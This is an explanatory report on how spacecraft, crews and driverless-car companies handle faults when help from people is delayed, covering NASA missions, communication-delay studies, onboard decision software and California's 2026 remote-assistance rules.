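The engineers therefore gave New Horizons a separate encounter mode for the nine days around the flyby. If a computer failed, the spacecraft would restart and return to its list of commands without waiting for Earth. According to Lakdawalla's notes, the interruption would last about seven minutes. The planners scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least that far apart, so one restart could not spoil both.

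The team set encounter mode to begin seven days before closest approach, because most of the top-priority observations began three days before closest approach and the team allowed four days to recover from safe mode. If a fault occurred before encounter mode began, the spacecraft could still enter safe mode and wait for help from Earth. The July fault occurred three days before encounter mode was due to begin, and the team completed the recovery in time.

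In encounter mode, the spacecraft keeps operating with a fault that nobody has diagnosed, which would be a foolish risk during cruise. If the restart had not fixed the fault, New Horizons might have damaged itself. But spending the Pluto flyby in safe mode would have been almost as great a loss to the mission.

A spacecraft cannot stop during a landing. The Perseverance rover took about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere in February 2021. A signal then needed about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was on the ground before anyone could know that the descent had begun.

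To enter orbit around a planet, an arriving spacecraft has to fire its engine against its direction of travel, or it will fly past. When Juno reached Jupiter in 2016, it needed to fire its engine for 35 minutes, and a signal took 48 minutes to reach Earth. If a fault had shut the engine down and Juno had waited for advice, the reply would have arrived more than an hour and a half later, too late to enter the planned orbit. For manoeuvres like these, engineers have to decide in advance which faults the software should ignore, which it should work around, and when it should restart the engine by itself.

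### Four tones from Deep Space 1

Safe mode handles emergencies, but engineers also want to know that a quiet spacecraft is healthy. In beacon operations, the spacecraft checks its own condition and transmits one of a few simple radio tones, each with a fixed meaning. Deep Space 1 had four:

| Tone | What it asks of the ground team | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | Everything is working |
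| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself after a passing error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time | The memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | Make contact immediately | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone |

The receiver only has to identify the tone, so a smaller antenna is enough, and this takes 15 minutes or less for most missions. The tone indicates how urgent a request is, so the team can rank requests before spending time on them. If contact is needed, the team books a large antenna and the spacecraft sends a summary of events since the last session.

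A missing tone is harder to interpret because it could mean that the spacecraft has failed, that its antenna points the wrong way, or that it is busy with something else. NASA considered a simpler scheme for the Spitzer Space Telescope, then known as SIRTF, in which the telescope would transmit only when it had a problem. Checking every two hours instead of every twelve would have revealed trouble sooner. But if controllers heard nothing, they could not have distinguished a healthy telescope from one too badly damaged to transmit. A regular "nominal" tone avoids this problem but uses some power and antenna time.

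Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the tones on Deep Space 1 between January and September 1999. In the most realistic test, run three times in April, the onboard software selected the tone and the engineer on the ground did not know which one to expect. The detector found the tone each time, but it was always the same one, so these tests provided little evidence of whether engineers could tell one message from another. In other tests, they detected all four tones.

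The transmission frequency drifted with the temperature of an onboard oscillator, which changed when the spacecraft turned to take navigation pictures. On 24 March, nobody had entered a 4.5 kHz correction, so the tones arrived at the wrong frequencies. The offset was nearly as large as the 5 kHz spacing between messages. The team recommended waiting about four hours after such turns for the temperature to settle.

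Deciding when something was wrong proved at least as hard. The software that summarised the spacecraft's condition raised an alarm when a reading left its normal range, and the team first set the limits just outside the values seen since launch. Several alarms went off within hours because the limits were in engineering units such as degrees, while the computer stored many readings as raw numbers. After the team fixed that, a programming error turned readings between 128 and 255 into negative numbers. Then temperatures fell below their limits only because Deep Space 1 was moving away from the Sun. This kind of change in conditions would also undermine KnowNo's guarantee.

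Later false alarms occurred when the spacecraft turned to take navigation pictures. The turns warmed or cooled parts of it in ways that its engineers considered normal, so the team gave the software different limits for different activities. For ten temperature sensors, the team also tried limits that a statistical program derived from earlier data. These limits triggered three alarms during the main mission. Two were false, and the third was still unexplained when DeCoste and colleagues wrote their report.

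A late redesign had made matters worse by separating the tone software from fault protection. The spacecraft still sent the urgent tone whenever it entered standby mode, but the two middle tones depended on the simpler limits. Sherwood and colleagues advised future missions to fully integrate the two systems.

The saving was only a forecast, because the mission did not rely on the tones during the trial. For an extended mission, the team expected to replace a four-hour weekly status check with a half-hour tone session and drop every other eight-hour data session. That would cut antenna time from 48 hours to 18 every four weeks, and save $18,248. The estimate left out the engineers' labour, where DeCoste and colleagues expected substantial further savings.

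### Hibernation on the way to Pluto

New Horizons was the first mission to use tones in regular operations, according to Spaceflight Now. For most of its journey it hibernated, spinning steadily with many of its systems off, while its main computer monitored the rest and sent a tone once a week. *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* (Stern, 2017) describes seven possible tones, one "green" for a healthy spacecraft and several shades of "red". New Horizons hibernated for about 250 weeks before Pluto. Bowman counts six red tones before the flyby, roughly one for every 40 weeks of hibernation.

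The arrangement still works more than a decade later. NASA (2026) announced in June that New Horizons had woken from a 321-day hibernation, its longest, during which it sent a green tone every week. The spacecraft was 5.9 billion miles away, and its signal took 8 hours 52 minutes to arrive.

Even at that distance, the signal's travel time is only a small part of the delay. If a fault occurs just after a weekly tone, the next tone is seven days away. The team then has to obtain antenna time, work out what is wrong and send a reply, which takes another nine hours to arrive. This arrangement works only for a spacecraft that can wait weeks for help.

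Hibernation's effect on staffing is harder to measure. Voyager needed about 450 people for flight operations, according to Centauri Dreams' *New Horizons* (2018), while Bowman's mission operations team for New Horizons varied between about 7 and 20 full-time posts. Hibernation explains only part of that gap, because Voyager was a pair of spacecraft with 1970s technology, and the two figures may not count the same jobs.

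Before launch, NASA expected New Horizons to need only about three staff positions for much of the cruise. After the team learned from a 2007 Jupiter flyby how much preparation an encounter takes, the mission obtained money for about four more. Some of the new controllers spent as little as a tenth of their time on New Horizons until the Pluto flyby approached, so they already knew the spacecraft when the workload rose. The planners used the quiet years to write and test the Pluto commands. Hibernation spared them routine monitoring, but the mission still needed people who knew the spacecraft well enough to rescue it in three days.

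### Decisions made on board

A healthy spacecraft may also need help from Earth because it has run out of instructions or faces a choice its commands do not cover. It has to stop less often if its software can make more of those choices.

Deep Space 1 also tested this idea in May 1999, when engineers handed control to a program called Remote Agent for a few days. They gave it goals instead of a timed list of commands. One part made a plan, another carried it out, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. During the first run, the program failed to switch off the ion engine on time because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. Ground tests had not revealed the error. The engineers ended the run and completed the remaining tests in a second, shorter one. In one of these tests, they simulated a thruster that would not fire, and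 Remote Agent switched to a way of steering that did not need it.

Rovers have gone furthest in making everyday decisions without waiting for Earth. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) cites Curiosity and Perseverance as examples of rovers that assess hazards and navigate for themselves because signals to and from Earth are delayed. A rover usually receives new commands about once a Martian day, so stopping for instructions about a rock can delay it by a day. Perseverance instead photographs the ground as it drives, builds a map and chooses a path to a destination that people have set. In its first Martian year, its navigation software evaluated the route for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove. The longest distance it covered without a person reviewing the route was about 700 metres.

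Perseverance can also choose what to study. After a drive, scientists would normally have to wait for pictures, pick a rock and send a command the next day. Instead, the rover's targeting software finds rocks in the pictures that match what the scientists have asked for, and points an instrument at them straight away. There is hardly any reason to check with scientists first, because a poor choice only means that the rover measures an uninteresting rock.

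Satellites near Earth have almost no signal delay, but there are many of them. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites use automated systems to decide when to move out of the way of other objects. SpaceX reported about 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024 and about 144,000 in the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day.

Speed and coordination are better reasons than labour cost for automating manoeuvres. Predictions of a close approach improve as it gets nearer, so deciding late avoids needless moves. Each move also changes which other satellites the moving one will pass. Labour cost alone would not rule out human approval. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 800 manoeuvres a day, the work would take 133 hours, which about two dozen full-time employees could handle. People are still useful for setting the risk level at which a satellite should move, which they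 can do once for the whole fleet.

Language models have so far been used for this work mainly on Earth. In December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes of more than 200 metres each that an AI model had planned from images of the terrain. JPL engineers checked the commands in a simulation before sending them. Using the model reduced the work of planning a drive, but the model was not on board the rover, which still received its instructions from Earth.

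In a thesis, Maranto put a language model in charge of a whole spacecraft, though only in the computer game Kerbal Space Program. The missions were set around Saturn's moon Enceladus, and one had a goal that the spacecraft could not achieve. The model's planning got worse as missions became more complicated. Better prompts and limits on the model's authority over the spacecraft helped. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the result is weak evidence of what a current one could do.

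The hardware may be the harder problem. Wang and colleagues reviewed work published up to October 2026 and concluded that engineers have not yet tested such models enough in space conditions. Radiation can corrupt a computer's output, and limited power can slow a large model so much that it acts on old observations. They describe a system in which operators approve the task, local software handles fast control, and a separate onboard program can reject or interrupt the model's actions.

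## Crewed missions when mission control answers minutes later

A probe in trouble can switch off most of its equipment and wait for Earth, but a spacecraft with people on board has to keep supplying air, power and cooling. On the International Space Station (ISS), about 400 kilometres up, mission control does nearly all the monitoring this requires and can step in within seconds. On a trip to Mars, news of a fault could take up to 22 minutes to reach controllers.

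### The team on the ground

*NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues) reports that more than 80 experts work at consoles every day, with over 600 years of combined experience with the space station's systems. The number falls slightly overnight, but someone is always monitoring. The astronauts usually cannot see the readings that the controllers watch, because nobody expects them to monitor anything. When astronauts make a repair, a controller follows along, often reads the steps aloud, and may have them pause while engineers debate what to do next. Controllers also operate equipment themselves, sometimes without the crew knowing.

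This is dedicated supervision with far more supervisors than astronauts, and it makes sense because having astronauts watch gauges would be very expensive. The station costs NASA about $4.1 billion a year, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024). If the four astronauts who usually work on NASA's side of the station each put in 40 hours a week, that comes to nearly $500,000 per working hour. This average overstates the cost of an extra hour, because NASA would spend most of the $4.1 billion anyway. NASA's 2021 price for companies was much lower, at $130,000 for an hour of an astronaut's time, up from $17,500.

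Four astronauts each working 40 hours a week could not keep even one console staffed around the clock.

The controllers rarely face an emergency. Buckland and colleagues put faults needing urgent diagnosis from the ground at 1.7 a year over the station's life, and three or four a year while it was new. On ten of the 11 crewed Apollo flights, astronauts relied heavily on mission control to handle a serious fault.

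A Mars mission with a long stay on the surface would last about three years. At the station's average rate, the crew would face about five urgent faults, with a 0.6 per cent chance of facing none. At the station's early rate, they would face nine to twelve. A Mars ship would be smaller than the station, which should mean fewer faults, but it would also be new, which could mean more. NASA gives its highest risk rating, red, to the danger that a crew could not cope with such faults on Mars missions and on lunar missions of more than 30 days.

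### A fault that cannot wait for an answer

One-way light time is the distance divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second.

| Destination | Distance | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 54.6 million km | 3 minutes 2 seconds | 6 minutes 4 seconds |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes 18 seconds | 44 minutes 35 seconds |

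Signal processing adds to these times. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) gives an expected round-trip communication delay of 5 to 14 seconds for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with 3 seconds on Apollo.

Suppose that a fault on a ship 20 light-minutes away becomes dangerous in 15 minutes, and that the ship reports it immediately:

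| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fault begins and the ship sends its readings |
| 15 | The fault becomes dangerous |
| 20 | Mission control sees the first sign of it |
| 40 | The earliest possible answer reaches the crew |

The answer comes 25 minutes too late even if the controllers decide instantly. Mission control can help only if

round trip + time to decide + time to carry out the answer ≤ time until danger

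If controllers need five minutes to decide and the crew needs four to act, this fault leaves six minutes for the signal's round trip. Even with Mars at its closest to Earth, the answer would arrive four seconds too late. In the ask-or-act rule, p includes only harm that help would prevent, so asking Earth about this fault has no value.

The crew may be able to extend the deadline, though. If switching off some equipment stretched the 15 minutes to three hours, there would be time for at most four questions and answers, depending on how long the controllers needed to think. In an emergency, a crew may therefore need to slow the fault down before looking for its cause.

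Delay alone is a poor guide to how much a ship must do by itself. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) proposes an "Autonomy Necessity Score" calculated from the round-trip delay. The score approaches 1 only when the delay exceeds 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A mission that scores 0.06 can in principle send every decision through the ground, while one that scores 0.8 cannot. But with a 40-minute delay, the score is the same for a slow leak, where the delay is harmless, as for a fault that must be fixed within 15 minutes, where it is fatal.

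Parisi and colleagues analyzed a 2013 case in which the pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut itself down because the loop was too cold. The other loop could not fully take over, so critical systems risked overheating. One controller began restarting the pump, while others worked out which systems to switch off or move to backup cooling. The astronauts carried on with their normal day. After half an hour the loop was still too cold, and engineers started testing a valve and searching manufacturing records held only on the ground. Four shifts of staff worked around the clock for 12 days, and in the end astronauts replaced the pump on a spacewalk.

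On a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth, four astronauts would have to handle the first hours themselves, including sorting through about 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one doing the work and the other checking it, while the other two decided what to switch off. That would leave no one to test the valve or write to Earth. Controllers would not risk sending commands, because they would not know what state the ship would be in when the commands arrived.

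Even the communication delay to the Moon could matter. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970, controllers believed the crew had 18 minutes of power left to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data in the command module's computer. Transferring the data normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went, and the astronauts repeated each instruction back. If that took 20 exchanges, a 14-second round-trip delay would have used up more than four and a half of the 18 minutes.

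Parisi and colleagues suggest rough thresholds for handing work to the crew. With a round-trip delay of 5 to 10 seconds, mission control may no longer catch mistakes in time. With a delay of one to five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around 10 minutes it probably has to handle everything that cannot wait. These are educated guesses, since they had no mission data to analyse for delays above three seconds.

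### Testing crews with a delay

In May and June 2012, NASA put four crews of four into a mock spacecraft in Houston, supported by eight flight controllers. Messages between the crew and the controllers took 50 or 300 seconds each way. Each commander was an astronaut who had flown, and the other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, such as inspecting the hull for meteor damage and testing soil for the ship's plants. In some runs a valve stuck open and a power converter failed, and in others a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

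The crews first worked with tools like those on the station: voice, static documents and simple alarms. They then repeated the exercise with text messages, software that diagnosed faults, and electronic procedures that the controllers could follow from the ground.

With the old tools, the crews' average workload rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one, on a ten-point scale where anything up to 3 is satisfactory. With the new tools, it did not rise and may have fallen. The crews finished about one activity fewer at the longer delay, whichever tools they had. Several people blamed the extra work on the waiting. After asking a question, a crew starts another job and then has to remember where it left the first one.

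All the crews used the new tools second, so practice may explain part of the benefit. But practice should have helped at both delays, and the tools made more difference at the 300-second delay. That fits Frank and colleagues' explanation that the crews needed less help from the ground.

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a similar test with real astronauts on the ISS. Three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way, and rated their performance, mood and communication after each. According to the summary in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), the astronauts' well-being and the quality of communication were significantly worse with the delay, and people reported stress and frustration.

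The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the delayed tasks were different jobs from the undelayed ones, and one of the four was the weekly cleaning. The study probably understates the trouble. NASA delayed only the conversation, so the controllers still saw the station's data live, which they could not do with a ship near Mars. The astronauts also wanted more tasks with a lot of back and forth, and more urgent ones.

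The most recent figures for a Mars-like delay come from Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, who studied the controllers during a 21-day simulation. With a delay of 20 minutes each way:

| Measure | No delay | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left unfinished | None | 16.7% |
| Record forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
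| Workload, routine tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Workload, tasks with a problem | 52.8 | 58.7 |

A third of the delayed tasks with a problem went unfinished, compared with an eighth of the routine ones. The smallest numbers that fit those figures are two tasks in six and three in 24, so a single task could change the result a lot. The controllers' stress did not change significantly with the delay.

Other experiments also found that delay makes work harder for the person giving advice. In Houston, the controllers' workload tended to rise with the delay even when they had the new tools, partly because the tools gave them more to keep up with. *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load* reports on an instructor who guided novices through stitching a simulated wound. Delay raised the instructor's workload score from 47 to 65, while the novices' scores did not change significantly.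 The novice can work on the wound during the delay, while the instructor can only wait to find out whether the last piece of advice arrived in time to help.

Karasinski and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and measured the effect of delay. The results were mixed. In one simulation with a three-minute delay, one message in five reached its destination, compared with four in five without the delay. In a laboratory study, teams with a communication delay took longer to repair faults, but teams without one may have been more likely to make the wrong repair. Crews in a 105-day Mars simulation liked having more freedom to plan their own work, but they got that freedom at the same time as the delay, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

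A shorter delay is not always easier to work with. During simulated Mars spacewalks, a support team with a five-minute one-way delay made hurried decisions because it still hoped to influence what the crew was doing. With a longer delay, it gave up that hope and took a more measured approach. Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023) reports a similar effect in conversation. Six pairs of volunteers solved space emergencies by voice with delays of 3 to 25 seconds, and rated delays below 10 seconds as worse than delays of about 15 seconds. The company suggests that people with a short delay talk as they normally would and so keep interrupting each other.

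That is only a dozen conversations, and the company makes a text tool for delayed communication, so it stands to gain from showing the limits of voice. Still, the delays are the ones Artemis crews can expect. Only two of the 15 studies in the NASA review covered them, and NASA's operations staff considered delay a lower priority for lunar missions. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* describes a laboratory study that should add to the evidence, with pairs of participants working at six delays from 0 to 12 seconds.

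### Tools for a crew on its own

The electronic procedures in the Houston test did some of the work a controller does for the station. They marked the crew's place, showed the relevant readings beside each step, and let the crew send commands from the same screen. The software could also run a series of steps by itself. On a busy ship, the crew could let it work through a routine procedure unwatched, and it would report only when a reading was not what the procedure required.

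The fault diagnosis software used a model of how the ship's parts connect and which readings each failure would disturb. For example, if two lamps go dark while a third on the same power supply stays lit, the supply must be working, so the software marks whatever else the two dark lamps share as suspect. It sorted the parts into good, bad and suspect, and recommended a procedure. One crew member had finished the recommended procedure by the time mission control confirmed it was the right one.

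Text messages made up only 11 to 13 per cent of communication in the test, but the crews valued them because they could read a message when they had time and go back to it later. A text reply can still be ambiguous. If a crew asks three questions in ten minutes, "yes, go ahead" could answer any of them. Braided Communications quotes a participant in an undersea simulation whose crew had matched answers to the wrong questions and only noticed when they went through the logs afterwards.

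In *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, Mosier and Fischer (2023) tested communication rules that help people keep track of which topic a message belongs to and what order the messages were sent in. The rules had separate versions for voice and text. In mission simulations, crews who had learned the rules rated their own exchanges with the ground as highly on days with a delay as on normal days, while untrained crews rated the delayed days much lower. Controllers complained that delay made it harder to assert themselves, a problem a message format can't fix.

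### When the software has the wrong answer

In another NASA experiment, space station crews used software to manage the analyser that checks their drinking water for organic carbon. The software planned the water tests, looked for faults and recommended what to do next. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* that crews used the software 22 times over seven months. Controllers on the ground kept their own assessment, so the researchers could check both the software and the crew against it.

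In the first fault, the analyser stopped because a sample bag was not full enough. The software suggested this cause, and the astronaut checked the bag and found it empty. The call to mission control was short and clear, whereas the same fault had previously led to a string of questions.

The software detected all four faults during the experiment but correctly diagnosed only two. One it misdiagnosed was a bad container of buffer solution, a fault the designers had not considered. The software recommended checking for water leaks, and so did the crew. In the other case, a failure elsewhere had heated the cabin, but the software attributed the problem to the analyser's own chiller because it had no data on cabin temperature.

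A single case cannot show whether automation bias led the crew to agree with the wrong advice about leaks. Checking for leaks might have been a reasonable first step for anyone with the same information. The crew lacked a second opinion from someone who had not read the software's answer. Mission control could provide one immediately to a crew on the station, but near Mars it would arrive most of an hour later, and by then the crew might have taken apart the wrong section of the instrument.

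The overall scores were high, but they should be read with care because most of the cases were normal. The crews judged correctly whether the analyser was working normally in 14 of 15 cases, but they missed one of the four abnormal ones. Another part of the software, which looked for unusual patterns in the data, agreed with the experts on 52 of 59 runs. The experts considered seven runs abnormal, so a program that called every run normal would also have scored 52. The pattern software was more useful than that because it caught five of the seven, though it also raised five false alarms.

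A crew could easily tolerate five false alarms in seven months. But if a Mars ship had 200 instruments that each behaved like this one, there would be nearly five false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take almost three hours of crew time a week. The crew could probably spare the time, but they would also learn to assume that alarms are false.

The crews spent at most 10 minutes a week on the analyser and the station's laptops, which the software also monitored. The station has tens of thousands of possible faults and responses. The experiment is good evidence that a crew can manage one instrument with this kind of help, but much weaker evidence of how a crew would handle 30 alarms at once.

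### Who may act when nobody is watching

Before a spacecraft may carry astronauts, it must meet NASA's human-rating requirements, which combine automation with human control. The spacecraft must be able to maintain any function whose loss would be catastrophic without depending on Earth. The crew must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft, and to override its software whenever taking manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.

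The override has to be on board. NASA's standard for crew equipment limits display delay to 50 milliseconds when astronauts fly by hand or monitor time-critical automatic flight control. A radio signal takes about 50 times as long to travel to the Moon and back.

A right to override the software does not help a crew that is asleep, outside the ship or busy with another emergency. Researchers differ on how much the software should then be allowed to do. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) proposes an onboard AI agent that can read data, question an astronaut or send a robot to look at something, but needs the crew's authorisation before it operates anything. Buckland and colleagues (2022) also leave urgent diagnosis to the crew, arguing that AI will not replace human creativity and problem-solving. That argument is much weaker now,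 and a better one is that an astronaut can inspect the problem in person.

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) describes software that, at Levels 1 and 2, can assess faults and suggest remedies but has no authority to carry them out. At Level 3, the software can act on its own plans for dealing with faults and risks without approval from the ground, but it must still submit plans for the mission as a whole. Frank, Iverson and colleagues give a practical reason for giving software more authority: a small crew cannot take over everything the ground does now. If every response needs an astronaut's approval, someone woken by a fault that must be handled within 15 minutes has to understand the problem and make a decision in that time.

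The water analyser results suggest one way to divide authority between software and people. The software was always right about whether there was a fault, but it identified the fault correctly only half the time. Four faults are far too few to set a policy, but detecting a fault is generally easier than explaining it. Software could therefore carry out reversible responses that need only detection, such as closing a valve or switching to a backup, without waiting for approval. Responses that depend on the diagnosis, or that use up something the crew cannot replace, could wait for a person's decision for as long as the fault allowed.

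Even a simple response can cause trouble. In 2013, the station's pump shut itself down to protect the cooling loop, and the shutdown put the other systems at risk. Switching things off is usually the safe choice for an uncrewed probe, but before software on a crewed ship switches off a part, it needs to account for what else depends on that part and how long the crew can do without it.

Wang and colleagues point out that designers also have to settle who can approve or cancel an action. For the 15-minute fault, the software could alert the crew at once, wait until minute 8 for an answer, and, if none came, take the least drastic step that would give them more time. Before going to bed, the crew could move that deadline to minute 4 or minute 12, depending on how much they trusted the software with that system.

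Such limits would matter most on a ship with nobody aboard. On a long-stay mission, the crew might spend about 15 months on the surface of Mars while the ship that will take them home waits empty in orbit. NASA designed software for a similar situation on Gateway, a station it planned for lunar orbit, where crews would have stayed for only a few weeks at a time. Its Vehicle System Manager would have run the schedule, distributed power and responded to faults across the station, one level above the software that managed each module.

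The astronauts on the surface would be close enough to their empty ship for a signal to reach it in under a second, at least when it was above the horizon or had a relay. They could therefore answer a request that would take Earth 40 minutes. But they could not look inside a bag or replace a pump from there. They would also have their own habitat to run, and time spent on the ship's alarms would leave less for the work they had travelled to Mars to do.

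## What the law requires of the people on call

NASA decides for itself when the software on its spacecraft may act without permission. But driverless taxis use public streets, so a government can set conditions for the companies that run them. These can cover who may work as a remote assistant and from where, how quickly assistants must answer, how many vehicles one assistant may serve, and what the company must record or publish.

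The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, which leaves the matter to the states. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that it calls the most comprehensive in the nation. The rules set strict requirements for answering the emergency services but leave staffing largely to the companies.

### Permits for drivers, training for assistants

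The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows SAE in distinguishing remote drivers from remote assistants. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements as Article 3.7 to commercial services.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permit from the DMV | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid |
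| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No condition |
| Company training and certification | For each type of task | For each type of request |
| Company plan for managing fatigue | Required | Not required |

The California DMV first proposed permits for assistants too. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped them after comments that assistants do not drive. It also accepted that permits would be a burden because these staff change jobs often. The first reason is weaker than it seems, since the agent in Austin did not drive either, and a wrong answer still led a car past a loading school bus. But a permit would mainly have checked that agent's driving record, which has little to do with reading a bus's lights on a screen.

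Training addresses that risk more directly. California requires companies to assess whether each person is ready for the type of request they will handle, but lets the companies write the tests and set the pass mark. Requiring a fatigue plan only for drivers also seems odd, since Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts.

The difference in paperwork gives companies a reason to classify a job as assistance. Tesla's staff, who can steer a car, would need permits to do so in California. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph is harder to classify. The DMV's form for reporting stuck vehicles has separate entries for a car that a remote driver drove away and a car that moved on a remote assistant's command, so the department probably regards such prompts as assistance.

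Whatever their job title, these staff must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This is useful if the software is about to do something dangerous, but it can also leave the vehicle stopped in a lane open to traffic.

California does not require the people on call to work in the United States. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies it questioned with assistants overseas. The office objects to the longer signal delay and to the risk that overseas centres may operate under foreign cybersecurity and data protection law, which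 a faster network would not change.

The licence requirement is a poor test of whether someone can do the job. Motional told Markey's office that all its assistants have US licences except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Those few could not assist vehicles in California, although seeing which lane is closed by cones does not require the physical ability to drive. The requirement would still allow someone with a Philippine licence who has never seen an American school bus to do the job. A short exam on local traffic rules would be a better test in both cases.

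The limits on working hours also have gaps. Remote drivers of heavy trucks, like other truckers, may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. According to the Assembly's briefing, remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, while a California taxi driver may drive for at most 12 hours in a day before taking a six-hour break.

### Thirty seconds for a firefighter

During the San Francisco blackout, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. California's legislature had passed a law on the problem in 2024, after complaints from the city's public safety officials, but the law's main duties did not take effect until 1 July 2026.

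Companies must now keep a dedicated telephone line open for emergency officials whenever their vehicles are on the road, and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each vehicle under 10,001 pounds also needs a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach someone just as quickly. Companies operating heavier trucks have a similar deadline for answering telephone calls.

The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, a term the regulations do not define. It could mean seeing the car's camera feeds or only its position on a map. The person does not have to be a trained remote assistant, because California also counts customer support and dispatching as remote operations support. But the company must have somebody available who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

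Call centres usually promise to answer a certain percentage of calls in time. California's deadline has no percentage, so it appears to cover every call, and no finite staff can guarantee that. In Erlang's model, the share of callers who wait longer than a time t is

P(wait) × e^(−(n − a) × t / handling time)

Suppose an emergency produces 12 calls an hour and each takes ten minutes, enough to keep two people busy on average. With three people answering, 42 per cent of callers would wait more than 30 seconds, compared with about 1.5 per cent if six were answering. On an ordinary day those six would have almost no calls, so a company will want to give them other work, such as handling crashes, but a blackout would increase both kinds of work at once.

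Emergency officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but that limit doesn't cover the time vehicles take to leave, and a car with passengers in heavy traffic could take much longer. A city has to prepare in advance, because the company has up to 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to use the system. A city that first gave notice during a blackout might not be able to use the system in time.

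None of these deadlines covers a vehicle's own request for help. A company could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds and still leave its cars waiting for minutes at dark junctions. The DMV requires companies to describe how they decide the number of assistants on duty, but it doesn't set a minimum number of assistants or a maximum number of vehicles per assistant. It also proposed that companies state how many people they have to retrieve stuck vehicles, where those people are and how quickly they respond, but withdrew the proposal after companies commented that the answers vary with conditions. The DMV could have allowed for that variation by asking for monthly averages and the longest response time.

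California requires companies to continuously monitor each driverless vehicle's status and communication link, over a network with a backup. Software can do this by checking that data keeps arriving, so the rule does not require a person to watch each vehicle full time. This monitoring should reveal a lost connection, but not a car that is driving into a closed lane when its software has detected no problem.

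### Reports of stuck vehicles

Before 2026, the DMV learned about many stuck vehicles from social media and the press. Companies must now report immobilisations every month. This requirement took effect 120 days after the rules did, which would be late August if the count began on 28 April. For each case, companies report the time, the place and how long the vehicle was stuck. They also report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether another of their vehicles was stuck within 50 metres.

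The definition leaves out most of the time vehicles spend waiting for help. A stop counts only if the vehicle was in an active travel lane, could not continue, and a person had to retrieve it or drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. If a remote assistant answers after ten minutes and the car then drives on by itself, the company apparently does not have to report the stop.

In the San Francisco blackout, at most about 64 of the 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or longer would have met the definition, because Waymo's cars resumed driving by themselves after the rest. The monthly reports should therefore give a good picture of how often companies have to rescue vehicles, but not of how often vehicles block the road while waiting for advice. Adding every stop of more than two minutes in a live lane would fix this, and Waymo has already shown that it can count them.

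The DMV gets more information from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum latency. California's regulator can therefore demand latency figures that Aurora and Tesla declined to give Senator Markey.

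The public may still not see these figures. Companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential business information if they justify it, and supply a redacted version for release under the state's public records law. The figures can also go out of date. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies submit important changes to the safety case within ten business days. A testing permit lasts two years, but a permit for commercial service has no expiry date. Its holder must submit an updated safety case when it applies for certain changes, such as a new area or type of road, or when the DMV requests one.

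If something goes wrong, the DMV can now reduce a fleet, limit its hours or roads, or require a person in each vehicle. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit, or do nothing. In November 2026, for example, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV could also reduce a fleet that has too few assistants, since fewer cars send fewer requests.

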